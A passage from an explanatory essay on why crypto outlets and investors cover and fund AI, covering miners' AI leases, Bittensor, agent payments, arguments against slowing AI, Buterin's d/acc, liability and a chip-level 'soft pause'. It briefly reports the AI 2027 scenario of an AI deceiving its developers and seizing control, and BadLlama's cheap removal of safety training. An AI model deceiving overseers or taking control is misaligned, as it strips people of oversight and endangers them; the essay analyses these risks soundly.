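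Brave New Coin also covers AI as a business. Three months before the Coxon article, the same reporter reported Amodei's warning that leading AI companies might need hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to pay for computing power (Ishtiaque, 2026, *Anthropic AI CEO Dario Amodei Warns $1 Trillion Compute Era Could Push*). The site tagged that article "Market". Warnings about bankruptcy and extinction both give readers with AI shares a reason to consider selling.

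### Famous founders and crypto slumps

Crypto journalists report almost anything Buterin writes, whatever the subject, because his opinions can affect Ethereum and its price. This explains a lot of the coverage of "My techno-optimism" but none of the coverage of Coxon, who had no role in crypto.

Another theory is that crypto outlets turn to AI when people lose interest in crypto. The Yudkowsky interview fits this theory, because FTX had just collapsed and bitcoin was worth little more than a third of its 2021 peak. But Bankless launched its AI podcast in the month that bitcoin reached a new record of more than $110,000. Bankless may have been preparing for the next slump, but a simpler explanation is that its staff and audience had become more interested in AI.

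A temporary fall in crypto prices also doesn't easily explain permanent AI coverage. Andrew Fenton started writing the AI Eye column for Cointelegraph's magazine in 2023, and BeInCrypto now has an AI and technology section.

### Fear of theft

Crypto users have a practical reason to care about some AI risks. Decentralised finance, or DeFi, replaces banks and brokers with smart contracts, whose code is usually public. An AI system that finds a flaw in such a contract may be able to take the money it holds at once, and no bank can reverse the payment.

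In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide because of cybersecurity concerns. Miller (2026) reported in *Washington Pulls the Plug on Anthropic's Most Powerful AI*, published by Brave New Coin, that the crypto industry had spent the previous week debating whether the models would help attackers or defenders more, a detail that a general reporter might have missed.

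This motive is probably strong, since a reader who ignores such a story might lose her savings. But it mainly leads to articles about hacking, which is a different problem from an AI that nobody can control. Someone can worry about criminals using an obedient AI to steal from crypto wallets and still think an uncontrollable AI is science fiction.

### Advertising and search traffic

AI stories can also be cheap to produce. Suppose a website earns $5 per thousand page views and pays its reporters $30 an hour. If a reporter spends two hours summarising a public resignation statement, the article costs $60 and needs 12,000 views to cover her pay. If she spends two 40-hour weeks investigating a crypto company, the article costs $2,400 and needs 480,000 views. A summary about something millions of people are searching for has a good chance of making a profit, even if it isn't about crypto.

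Brave New Coin probably wanted people searching for the day's news about Anthropic and OpenAI to find its Coxon article. One small clue is the file name of the article's picture, "anthropic-openai-news-today-image1". Hardly any readers look at file names, but search engines use them to work out what a picture shows.

Sponsors can benefit from a popular AI episode too. The advertisers on the Yudkowsky interview included Kraken, a crypto exchange, and MetaMask, which makes software for storing and using tokens. They were presumably happy to reach a larger audience, regardless of the topic that attracted it. It is hard to tell how much extra traffic AI risk brings, because outlets rarely publish traffic figures by subject.

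### Conviction

Commercial motives don't rule out sincere ones. Adams sounded frightened, and in the part of the show where he normally gives listeners something to do, he directed them to MIRI. He and Hoffman then looked for people who could tell them whether Yudkowsky was right. If they had only wanted to frighten people, they would have had little reason to spend an hour and a half on the other side, although a title promising that "We're NOT Going to Die" also gets clicks.

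Journalists' convictions can also lead them to dismiss the risk of extinction, as seems to have happened at Unchained. Their convictions explain the tone of an article better than they explain why an outlet covers AI at all.

Investor interest and the search for traffic probably explain most routine AI coverage, while fear of theft explains many of the articles about hacking. Conviction mattered most at Bankless in early 2023, when the hosts dropped their planned discussion of crypto because they no longer saw the point of it.

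### Owners and conflicts of interest

Crypto outlets often have owners, lenders or sponsors in the industry they report on. The worst known case involved The Block, a crypto news and research company. In December 2022, Axios revealed that The Block's chief executive, Michael McCaffrey, had secretly received $43 million in loans from Bankman-Fried's Alameda Research. He used $12 million to buy out other investors, $15 million to fund the company and $16 million partly for property in the Bahamas. McCaffrey resigned. The Block said that nobody else at the company had known about the loans and that it had seen no sign that he tried to influence its coverage of FTX.

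Even without interference in the coverage, readers of The Block's articles about Bankman-Fried, including those about his charity, couldn't take the loans into account because they didn't know about them. Readers can more easily allow for a conflict of interest that has been disclosed. Bankman-Fried's family foundation had also awarded a grant to Future Perfect, the section of the general news site Vox that covers AI risk and effective altruism. Vox disclosed the grant when Kelsey Piper published Bankman-Fried's messages there. His money therefore created conflicts outside the crypto press too, and the main difference was whether the public could find out about them.

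CoinDesk's reporting on Alameda shows that a conflict of interest doesn't always decide what journalists publish. When CoinDesk reported on Alameda's balance sheet in November 2022, it belonged to Digital Currency Group, which also owned the crypto lender Genesis. The report contributed to FTX's collapse, which helped to bankrupt Genesis two months later and badly hurt Digital Currency Group. A year after the report, the crypto exchange Bullish, whose backers include Peter Thiel, bought CoinDesk. Thiel has criticised people who want to restrict AI. His views are a reason to watch how CoinDesk covers AI regulation, but they aren't evidence of interference.

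Decrypt, another large crypto news site, began inside ConsenSys, the company that makes MetaMask, and became independent in 2022. ConsenSys's founder, Joseph Lubin, co-founded Ethereum with Buterin. Bankless discloses that its writers own crypto.

These interests affect crypto coverage more directly than coverage of AI risk. An exchange earns fees when people trade, so its owner has a reason to want positive articles about tokens. It is much less clear whether the owner would gain from articles that make AI sound dangerous, since they attract readers but could also discourage people from buying AI tokens.

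Some outlets also use AI to help write their articles. CoinDesk attaches a notice to some articles saying that AI tools generated parts of the text and that editors checked it. Using these tools makes it even cheaper to summarise AI news. It could also spread mistakes, since a tool that rewrites another site's article won't check the facts with a company such as Anthropic.

### What a proper study would measure

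No one seems to have done a systematic content analysis of how crypto publications cover AI risk. The articles about Buterin and Coxon show what some journalists wrote, but not how often crypto journalists write about AI risk or whether they are unusual among journalists in doing so.

A good study would take a random sample of AI articles published since 2022 by several crypto outlets and several general technology outlets. Two people would read each article separately, without knowing which outlet published it. They would record whether it mentioned extinction, hacking or investments, whether it had any connection to crypto, and whether the reporter had asked an independent expert or only summarised someone else's work. If the readers often disagreed, the categories would need clearer definitions.

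The researchers could then test the explanations against each other. If crypto outlets turn to AI when their usual subject is dull, AI's share of their articles should rise when crypto trading falls. If they cover AI mainly because they fear theft, that share should jump after large hacks. The outlets' private traffic figures would help show whether editors publish more about AI risk after an article on it does well.

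Researchers could test whether a publication's owner affects its coverage of AI risk by comparing CoinDesk's articles before and after Bullish bought it. They would also need to check how other outlets' coverage changed over the same period, because the sale came a few days after OpenAI's board fired Altman, when almost every publication was starting to write more about AI.

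## Why do crypto investors put money into AI, and why do many oppose slowing it?

Crypto investors have moved into AI mainly because it is growing quickly and they already own things it needs, such as capital, electricity contracts and software for moving money. Many of them also oppose slowing AI down. This is harder to explain by their holdings, since some people who own both tokens and AI shares want governments to restrict the most powerful models.

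### Venture firms that hold both

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the Silicon Valley venture firm founded by Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, started a $350 million crypto fund in 2018 and had raised $9.8 billion over five such funds by May 2026. That month a spokesperson said the newest fund, worth $2.2 billion, was "100% dedicated to investing in crypto entrepreneurs". In October the firm renamed its crypto unit a16z Frontier and opened the same fund to AI and robotics, according to *Venture giant Andreessen Horowitz drops ‘crypto’ from name of blockchain fund* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Chris Dixon, who leads the unit, said the label "crypto company" matters less now that ordinary businesses use blockchains behind the scenes. His new brief also includes medicine and networks that connect people with AI agents, according to *Andreessen Horowitz Renames Crypto Fund as a16z Frontier, Broadening Scope*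 (EconoTimes, 2026).

Paradigm had made the same move in July. It manages nearly $12 billion, according to The Block's *Paradigm raises $1.2 billion fourth fund* (2026). In *Announcing Our Fourth Fund* (2026), Paradigm lists companies that make delivery drones and space defences alongside crypto exchanges, and praises Nous Research, one of its AI investments, for "keeping AI open". Framework Ventures, a smaller crypto investor, raised $400 million in June for crypto, AI, robotics and energy, according to Fortune (2026).

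A venture fund has to invest its money within a few years, so a shortage of promising crypto start-ups pushes it towards other industries. That seems enough to explain these moves into AI. If the funds were acting on a strong belief in decentralization, we would expect different investments. Andreessen Horowitz has also backed OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed, and Paradigm worked with OpenAI on a security test.

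### Bitcoin miners as landlords

Bitcoin miners can reuse their sites for AI, but not their mining machines, which can only work on Bitcoin's puzzle. The sites have land, buildings and, above all, a connection to the electricity grid, which a new data centre may have to wait years for. Their cooling equipment is less useful, because AI chips pack much more heat into each rack and often need liquid cooling. Analysts at the bank Oppenheimer, in a note that MEXC reposted, thought renewable power, suitable land and fibre-optic connections had helped the miner TeraWulf attract AI clients. Ethereum miners used graphics chips, which can also run AI models, and CoreWeave, a large AI computing company, began as an Ethereum miner.

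Core Scientific went bankrupt in December 2022, when bitcoin was cheap. It now makes most of its money from colocation, which means that customers install their own chips in its buildings and pay for space and power. Core Scientific (2026) reported these results for April to June:

| | AI colocation | Its own Bitcoin mining |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $136.7 million | $21.5 million |
| Cost of electricity | $35.1 million, which customers repay | $17.9 million |
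| Revenue per dollar of electricity | $3.90 | $1.21 |
| Gross margin | 59% | −56% |

In mid-July the company was charging AI customers for 437 megawatts, which it said was worth about $635 million a year, or $1.45 million a megawatt. The results don't give a matching figure for mining, but it can be estimated from the electricity bill. If the company pays 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, a megawatt of mining machines running all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours, which costs $438,000, and brings in about $528,000 of bitcoin. Each megawatt would then bring in nearly three times as much from AI customers as from mining. The ratio is about 3.4 if power costs 4 cents and 2.3 if it costs 6 cents.

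Revenue isn't profit, however, and in the first half of 2026 Core Scientific spent almost $1.2 billion on construction, equipment and land and borrowed about $4.3 billion.

Mining was also having a bad year, but TeraWulf's AI leases earned more per megawatt than its mining had even in a good year. From July to September 2025, when bitcoin cost more than $100,000, TeraWulf (2025) had revenue of $50.6 million, nearly all from mining. It had 250 megawatts of mining capacity, according to MEXC. Counting all the revenue as mining gives about $810,000 a megawatt at an annual rate. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned $31.9 million from AI leases and entered the next quarter with 102 megawatts online, according to The Block's *TeraWulf’s HPC leasing revenue jumps 52%, widening lead over bitcoin mining* (2026). That comes to about $1.25 million a megawatt at an annual rate.

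Crypto miners are moving into AI quickly. Core Scientific's colocation revenue reached $215.4 million in the third quarter, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). IREN, an Australian miner that buys AI chips and rents out the computing power, nearly tripled its AI revenue to $200 million in the same quarter. Its mining revenue fell from $67 million to $28 million, according to Telecompaper's *Iren AI Cloud revenue nearly triples to USD 200 mln*.

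These companies can prefer AI tenants without having any opinion about superintelligence. Some of the tenants, such as Anthropic, worry about it a lot. Quartr's *TeraWulf (WULF) Q3 2025 earnings summary* lists a $19 billion lease with Anthropic. A landlord with a signed 15-year lease gets paid even if AI development slows, as long as the tenant survives, but it needs demand to keep growing to fill new buildings.

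### Tokens for decentralized AI

Other investors buy tokens in networks that try to produce AI without a central company. In an interview that a16z published, Dixon described one of his firm's investments, Gensyn, as a network through which people rent out spare computing power, much as homeowners rent out rooms on Airbnb.

Bittensor goes further and pays for the output of AI models. It has its own token, TAO, and more than a hundred separate markets known as subnets. Each subnet has a task, such as answering questions, predicting prices or training a model. The payments work like this:

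1. The subnet's owner writes a program that defines the task and how to score it.
2. People known as miners run AI models, which respond to requests from other participants known as validators.
3. Each validator scores the miners and posts the scores to the blockchain. Its scores count in proportion to its stake, meaning the tokens that it and its supporters have locked up.
4. The network cuts any score that is higher than validators with at least half of the stake will support.
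5. About every 72 minutes, the network pays out newly created subnet tokens. Miners share 41% according to their scores, validators and their supporters share another 41%, and the subnet's owner gets 18%. Validators earn more if they agree with the consensus.
6. Anyone who wants TAO can swap the subnet's tokens for it in a trading pool.

Suppose three validators, Ann, Ben and Carl, hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake. They score Mia's model at 20%, 30% and 90% of the miners' reward, and Carl is secretly Mia's business partner. Ben and Carl together hold 60% of the stake and both support a score of at least 30%, but only Carl supports anything higher. The network therefore cuts his score to 30%. Mia's average score, weighted by stake, is then 26% instead of the 41% it would have been with Carl's original score.

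This protects the subnet against a dishonest minority but not against dishonest validators who hold most of the stake. Miners also have a reason to raise their scores even when that makes their models less useful. If a subnet rewards answers that resemble those of a well-known model, miners may earn more by copying that model than by improving on it.

Most of the money doesn't come from customers either. Bittensor has created about 3,600 TAO a day since it halved the rate in December 2025, so each $100 increase in TAO's price adds about $360,000 to the daily subsidy. A miner can earn a good living from a model that nobody outside the network pays to use, as long as investors keep buying TAO.

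### Payments for AI agents

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on its own, such as researching and booking a trip. It can hold a private key and so control tokens, though it can't open a bank account in its own name. Crypto payments can also be very small. An American website that accepts cards might pay 30 cents plus 2.9% per payment, so it would lose money by charging a cent for an article.

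In 2025 the exchange Coinbase introduced x402, a standard that uses an old web status code for "payment required". When an AI agent requests an article, for example, the website returns a price and a payment address. The agent repeats the request with a signed stablecoin payment, and the website checks the payment and sends the article. Paradigm and the payments company Stripe are building a blockchain called Tempo for stablecoins and agents.

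A tricked agent can also lose its owner's money within seconds, and usually nobody can reverse the payment. However, these systems are more centrally controlled than they might seem, because the companies that issue the largest stablecoins can freeze the tokens at a particular address.

### The case against slowing AI

Marc Andreessen made the best-known argument against slowing AI in two essays. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), he wrote that AI is "math – code – computers" and has no more desire to kill anyone than a toaster does. He thought the fear of extinction was a category error, because living things evolved a drive to survive and software has none. He was more afraid that China would get ahead and use AI to spread authoritarian control.

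He also borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's idea of "Baptists and bootleggers". When America banned alcohol, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was evil, and bootleggers profited from it by selling alcohol illegally. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe AI is dangerous, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want a cartel of "government-blessed AI vendors" that start-ups and open models can't compete with. He thought the bootleggers usually win, and that anyone who gets a salary or a grant for spreading alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger too.

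Andreessen's argument is a reasonable warning about how rules get written. OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency a few weeks earlier, and large companies can afford paperwork that would ruin a small one. But whether AI is dangerous doesn't depend on who profits from regulating it, just as alcohol causes liver disease no matter who profits from a ban. By Andreessen's test, investors who profit from the absence of rules are bootleggers too. Big AI companies also haven't supported regulation as consistently as the theory predicts, since OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill in 2024.

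Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, was more extreme. It argued that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and that preventing such an AI from existing "is a form of murder". If an AI system could find a cancer treatment a year earlier, a year's delay would kill people. But the argument is much weaker if developing AI faster also raises the chance that it kills everyone, so it depends on the earlier essay being right that this chance is negligible.

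The manifesto's list of "patron saints" includes Beff Jezos, the online name of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who helped start e/acc in 2022. Verdon bases his argument on thermodynamics. Living things capture energy and turn it into waste heat, and intelligent ones get better at finding new sources of it, so he thinks growth in intelligence is a natural tendency that people should help along. An early statement of e/acc's principles expressed "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". On this view, it wouldn't necessarily be a disaster if machines replaced people. But physics can't show that this growth is good or that people should promote it, just as a forest fire's efficiency at turning energy into heat doesn't give anyone a duty to spread it.

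Verdon also makes the more familiar argument that regulation would put AI in the hands of a few companies and governments. Many people in crypto agree with this argument but have no interest in thermodynamics.

Thiel made a version of this argument in a 2018 debate at Stanford with Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, when he called crypto libertarian and AI communist. Central planners failed partly because they couldn't know enough about what millions of people wanted and did. A government with enough data and AI might do better, and could also watch everyone. Thiel has since said that he fears existential risks less than a world government that people accept because it promises to protect them from those risks.

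People can use each technology in the way his contrast describes, but they don't have to. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released many of the strongest open-weight models. Bitcoin has become more centralized, and two groups of miners often produce about half of its new blocks.

Balaji Srinivasan, a former Andreessen Horowitz partner and Coinbase executive, expects AI to be "polytheistic", with many strong models that have different values and none ruling everybody. A community that dislikes the answers from one company's model could use another. Erik Voorhees, who founded the crypto exchange ShapeShift, makes a similar case about censorship. He used to call for the separation of money and state, and in 2024 he published *The Separation of Mind and State*, an essay introducing Venice. Venice is an AI company that offers open-weight models with few restrictions and says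 it keeps no record of conversations. Voorhees argues that if people do much of their thinking with AI, whoever controls the AI controls what they can think about.

### Is concentrated power the greater danger?

These writers disagree about a lot, but most of them rely on something like this argument:

1. AI will give a lot of power to whoever controls it.
2. To slow AI down, some authority must decide who may build it.
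3. That authority will probably favour a few large companies, or use the technology for itself, and it may be impossible to remove.
4. If many people have powerful AI, they can defend themselves against anyone who misuses it.
5. So slowing AI is more dangerous than letting it spread.

The third step deserves to be taken seriously because past dictators needed soldiers to obey them and informers to find their opponents, and AI might replace both. People who work on AI safety worry about this too. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how the leaders of an AI company or a government could seize power using AI systems loyal only to them.

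The fourth step is much weaker. Suppose each holder of a dangerous model independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with it in a given year. The chance of a catastrophe that year is 0.5% with five holders and 63% with 1,000. Someone like Voorhees could answer that the five are more dangerous because nobody can resist them. If each of the five had a 1-in-10 chance of trying to take over, the chance that at least one would try is 41%. Nobody knows the real numbers, and they probably differ between kinds of danger.

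The argument for wide access to AI is strongest when the threat is hacking, because the same model that finds a flaw for an attacker can help thousands of companies fix it. The argument looks much weaker for biological weapons, because one group might need only a few weeks to release a virus, while everyone else would need months to make and distribute a vaccine. If an AI escapes human control, having many systems helps only if some of them reliably work for people, and Yudkowsky denied on Bankless that any would.

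The second step also has a gap, because a rule could apply only to the few companies that train the largest models and exempt students and small start-ups. Opponents reply that such limits usually expand, as income taxes did after starting with the rich, and that cheaper computers make this more likely by letting small developers do what only large ones could do before.

### Where could anyone stop a dangerous system?

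When a company keeps a model on its own computers, it can block dangerous requests, ban a user or withdraw the model. A government can order it to do so, as the United States did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic suspend two models worldwide. An AI-safety advocate sees that order as evidence that an off switch can work, while someone like Voorhees sees it as evidence that a single government can take a tool away from everyone on Earth.

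Once a model's weights are released, nobody can shut the model down, because nobody can recall all the copies. Users can also undo its safety training. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues did this to one of Meta's models for less than $200 without making it much less capable.

Open weights spread some power, but not all of it. Anyone with the hardware can use and change an open model, but one with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes of memory even in compressed form, so most people will still rely on a company to run it. Someone also has to train the next model. Dixon admitted in the a16z interview that the openness of today's models is "a little fragile", since their makers often keep the data process secret and could stop releasing models at any time. *Who Will Own the Internet?*, a16z's show notes, presents a choice between an open ecosystem and "a handful of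 centralized players", but a few large companies can supply the open models too. A government would still have a chance to stop a dangerous open model before its release.

Decentralized training could remove that chance as well. Ordinary training needs chips in one place because they constantly exchange updates. In decentralized training, each site trains its own copy of the model for perhaps a hundred steps before the sites average their changes. This requires far less communication, so the sites can use the normal internet. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used this method to train a 10-billion-parameter model on up to 112 chips across three continents.

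That was tiny by the standards of leading companies. The research group Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralized training runs used about a thousandth as much computing power as the largest ordinary ones, but were growing roughly 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for ordinary runs. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink fourfold a year and close in about five years. That may well not happen, because volunteers with spare chips are unlikely to keep growing faster than companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

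Supporters of open models can fairly reply that a closed company might itself build the dangerous system, and that outsiders can't check its safety claims without access to the model. Independent researchers have also learned a lot from open weights. AI-safety advocates can answer that a company that wrongly keeps a model closed can still release it a year later, but it can't undo a release. Their argument seems better when a model might help someone cause a pandemic, but it gives little reason to restrict the great majority of models, which are nowhere near that dangerous.

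The crypto industry's own money has mostly made AI easier to stop. Miners are putting billions of dollars into huge buildings with known addresses and enormous electricity bills, although tokens for decentralized training get a lot of attention. Core Scientific lists 11 sites in seven American states, and an inspector could visit them all in two weeks.

### Interest and conviction

What people own does not seem to explain why they oppose slowing AI, since people with similar investments disagree about it. Tallinn has invested in both crypto and Anthropic, but in 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The pause would have applied to Anthropic too, so it is hard to explain his signature as an attempt to protect his shares. Buterin and McCaleb have also put crypto fortunes into AI safety.

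Investors' views on slowing AI may depend more on what kind of AI company they own than on whether they own crypto. Andreessen Horowitz backs many start-ups that would struggle with expensive licences, and Andreessen defends open models. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, answered him in 2024 by asking whether he would open-source the Manhattan Project. Both men took the side that suits their investments. Self-interest could explain this, but investors also choose companies they already believe in.

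The order of events can help to separate conviction from financial interest. Voorhees had moved to New Hampshire with a libertarian movement before he discovered Bitcoin in 2011, so his distrust of the state came first. Thiel wanted PayPal to weaken governments' control over money a decade before Bitcoin existed. He later gave money to MIRI and then turned against the people who want to restrict AI, which looks more like a change in his views than in his investments. Verdon is harder to judge, because he started both e/acc and an AI chip company in 2022.

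Investors' experience with regulators probably matters too, whatever assets they own. Those who believe regulators treated crypto unfairly will expect the same in AI. The SEC sued Coinbase in June 2023, and three months later the company's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wrote, "Count me as someone who believes AI should not be regulated." He argued that regulation kills competition despite good intentions. Andreessen said in late 2024 that banks had cut off about 30 technology founders. By his own account of private meetings, Biden administration officials also told him they would allow only a few large companies to lead in AI.

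Crypto investors seem to choose their investments out of self-interest, but to base their views on slowing AI more on conviction and experience. Self-interest probably also affects how hard they fight a slowdown, since few people would pay for a political campaign, as Andreessen Horowitz has, without something to gain from it.

### Truth Terminal

All these motives played a part in the 2024 case of a chatbot called Truth Terminal. Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher in New Zealand, had set up long conversations between two copies of Anthropic's Claude, which invented a mock religion based on an obscene internet joke. He trained an open-weight model from Meta on material from these experiments and gave it a Twitter account, where it posted about the religion and about wanting money and freedom. Andreessen found it funny and sent it $50,000 in bitcoin as an unconditional grant.

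That October, a stranger created a memecoin named after the religion, Goatseus Maximus, and the bot promoted it. Within about five weeks the coins were worth more than $1 billion on paper. Headlines called the bot the first AI millionaire because of the tokens people had sent to its wallet. The coin later lost more than 90% of its value.

Ayrey described the project as a study of how ideas spread between AI systems and people, and as a warning about alignment. The warning had some merit, since crude posts from a bot with no plan had led thousands of people to move money. But the bot didn't act alone, because Ayrey approved its posts, a person created the coin, and traders bought it hoping to sell at a higher price. Talk of an AI escaping human control was also very effective advertising for the coin. People who bought near the peak lost money.

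## What does Vitalik Buterin propose about AI risk, and who disagrees?

Vitalik Buterin thinks AI could kill everyone, but also that any government or company powerful enough to prevent this might become a dictatorship that nobody could remove. AI-safety advocates tend to worry more about the first danger, and people in crypto more about the second. Buterin's programme, d/acc, is meant to reduce both dangers, but people on both sides think he has underestimated the one that worries them most.

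### Why he makes an exception for AI

Buterin welcomes most new technology. In "My techno-optimism", published in November 2023, he argued that delaying it usually does more harm than people realise, and that people have generally fixed problems caused by technology, such as smog and acid rain, with better technology.

Buterin argued that AI is different because it is "a new type of mind that is rapidly gaining in intelligence" (quoted in FXStreet's *Vitalik Buterin*, 2023). Unlike a gun or a printing press, an AI system might act against people on its own. He thought there was a serious chance that AI would replace humans as the dominant species. He also cited a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers typically put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5% to 10%, which he compared to a person's chance of dying from something like an injury rather than a disease.

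### Making defence easier than attack

The "d" in d/acc stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. "Differential" means choosing which technologies to speed up. Buterin wants to speed up the ones that protect people without requiring them to trust whoever is in charge.

Buterin thinks people are freer where defence is easy. Switzerland's mountains made it hard to invade, so the Swiss could manage without a powerful ruler, while people on the Mongolian steppe needed a warlord to protect them because an army could arrive at any time. If raiders could steal $10,000 worth of grain from a village, a cheap wall that raised the cost of a raid to $20,000 would deter them. Without an effective wall, the village would have to pay whoever had the biggest army for protection, and that person might never leave. But defences can also help a tyrant, as castles helped medieval lords,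 so Buterin wants ordinary people to control the defences.

He groups the technologies he wants into four areas:

| Area | Threats | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | War, disasters and blackouts | Solar panels and batteries |
| Biological | Natural and engineered diseases | Air filters, wastewater monitoring, open-source vaccines |
| Cyber | Hacking | Secure chips, software that comes with a mathematical proof that it works |
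| Information | Lies, scams and manipulation | Prediction markets, Community Notes (corrections that users write for posts on X) |

In his January 2025 essay *d/acc*, Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Wastewater tests and social media have given early warning of previous outbreaks, and buildings already filter their air. Pocket testers get a software update for the new virus a day after scientists publish its genetic sequence. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester detects the virus and stay at home if they are infected, and the pandemic is over in two months.

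Cleaner air, masks and testing could end an outbreak without stopping every infection, regardless of whether the virus came from a bat, a terrorist or an AI system. If each infected person would normally infect three others, cleaner air might cut that to 1.5, and masks and testing might cut it by another 40%, to 0.9. Each group of 100 cases would then lead to 90 more, then 81, and so on until the outbreak died out.

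Buterin explains the programme partly by what goes wrong without each part of it. He argues that decentralizing AI while neglecting defence may prevent a dictatorship for a while, but if attacking is easy, either there will be a catastrophe or someone will take over by offering protection. If control is centralized for safety, the people in charge may cause the disaster themselves. Countries that simply try to stop technological progress will fall behind whoever cheats. He debated the first of these positions with Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who helped start e/acc, in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), where they discussed whether anyone can or should steer AI's progress.

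### What if there is only one try?

AI-safety readers of the 2023 essay objected that smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer had all existed for years before anyone fixed them, but that if the first superintelligent AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to build a better version. Yudkowsky also made this point on Bankless.

Buterin can fairly answer that he wants people to build defences in advance. An air filter installed against flu will also remove an engineered virus. But people learned to make good filters by testing them against real particles, and they can't test a defence against a superintelligence before one exists. The defences might have a weakness no human would think of.

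Wei Dai, the inventor of b-money, was sympathetic to d/acc but doubted that AI would improve defense as quickly as attack. His best example was manipulation. A company can train an AI to sell more insurance using a clear measure of success, because each customer either buys the insurance or doesn't. Training an AI to protect customers from manipulation is harder, because the company has to distinguish people who were tricked from people who changed their minds after hearing a good argument. There is no simple measure of that, so the attacker's AI might improve faster.

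Dai also suspected that AI would favour large organisations. A big company wastes a lot of effort because its staff misunderstand each other and want different things, but a thousand copies of one AI system might not have these problems. If so, decentralized institutions could lose to centralized ones even if nobody wanted that. His third worry was that AI may create new ethical problems faster than it helps people solve them, because researchers can train AI on scientific questions by checking its answers but can't do this nearly as well in philosophy.

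### Liability

The criticism that most impressed Buterin was that building defences would be a good plan if superintelligence were 50 years away, but it might arrive in about six, so someone also had to slow down the dangerous work. In his 2025 essay, he considered what laws he would support if the critics were right.

Buterin started with reasons to be careful about AI safety laws. California's 2024 AI safety bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. He hadn't thought the bill threatened open-source AI, but the cost threshold soon looked fragile, because the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a leading model for about $6 million. He also thought armies were the most likely to create a disastrous superintelligence, and governments usually exempt their own armies from safety laws.

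His first choice was therefore liability, which means letting people sue for the harm that AI causes. Lawmakers wouldn't have to guess what future AI will look like. He considered several possible defendants:

- **Users** decide what the AI does, so he thought they were the most natural choice. They would want tools that do what they ask, and he hopes companies would respond by building "mecha suits for the human mind" instead of independent artificial beings. However, many users couldn't afford to pay for a disaster.
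- **Deployers**, the companies that run models for users, and **developers**, who build them, have more money and a lot of influence over safety.
- **Owners of equipment that an AI takes over** would also pay. If an AI hacked a laboratory's machines and used them to make a virus, the laboratory would be liable, so it would have a good reason to improve its security beforehand.

Making equipment owners liable is the most original of these ideas, and it would encourage the defences that d/acc needs. But liability works badly for the largest disasters. Nobody would be left to sue after human extinction, and even when people survive, a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company with $10 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 million, so it has far too little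 reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance would help a bit.

### The soft pause

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support a way of cutting the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. He thinks a year in which everyone treats AI as an emergency could be worth a hundred years of complacency. If the supply of AI chips doubled every year, a 90% cut would return it to its level about three years and four months earlier, and a 99% cut to its level more than six and a half years earlier.

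He suggested this mechanism:

1. Manufacturers put a secure component into every AI chip made for data centres, but not into laptops or phones.
2. Once a week, three major international bodies each publish a digital signature. At least one of the three has no links to any military.
3. The component lets the chip run for another week only if it receives all three signatures.
4. In an emergency, one or more of the bodies stop signing, and the chips shut down.

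The signatures aren't specific to particular chips, so nobody can keep one data centre running without keeping all of them running. This makes it hard to exempt an army or a favoured company. Consumer computers would keep working, which is partly why Buterin calls the pause "soft". He expects that governments would be discouraged from extending the system to laptops because having to go online every week would be too annoying. Random inspections could check that manufacturers had installed the component.

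The proposal is a serious answer to the problem of stopping AI without giving one government control over it. It would also work on open-weight models, at least large ones, because it stops the chips, so nobody has to recall the models. But any one of the three bodies could shut down almost all the AI in the world, including AI that hospitals and banks had come to rely on, and might threaten to do so to get something else. Chips made before the system began wouldn't have the component. The feature that makes the system fair would also make it hard to adopt, because the American and Chinese governments would both have to let outsiders switch off their military data centres.

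Buterin compares his plan with that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wants the United States to win the AI race and then force China to accept limits. Buterin thinks it would be safer to restrict everyone equally. Aschenbrenner's plan is easier to start, since it needs only one country's agreement, but it gives China a strong reason to race.

Buterin describes both liability and the pause as stopgaps, since he expects a laptop to do what a supercomputer could do five years earlier. The time gained would go towards building better defences and, eventually, merging with AI. He wants people to use AI as a tool for now, then connect themselves to it more closely through devices that read signals from muscles or the brain, until humans and machines are superintelligent together. He offers this as a way to avoid becoming the machines' pets. The partnership may not last,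 because if AI becomes as much better than people at everything else as it already is at chess, the human half will mostly slow the machine down. Others have objected that altering human brains is an odd way to begin protecting human values.

### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how superhuman AI might arrive. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly. In the worse of the story's two endings, an American company ignores signs that its AI is deceiving it. The AI gains the government's trust, makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart and takes control of the economy. In 2030 it secretly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases and then triggers them.

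Buterin replied that July. He expected superhuman AI to take longer, but he mostly argued on the scenario's own terms. In the scenario, AI can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029, yet ordinary people's defences hardly improve. He thought this was inconsistent, because a society with such good medicine would probably also have excellent air filters, constant testing for new viruses and quick treatments for them.

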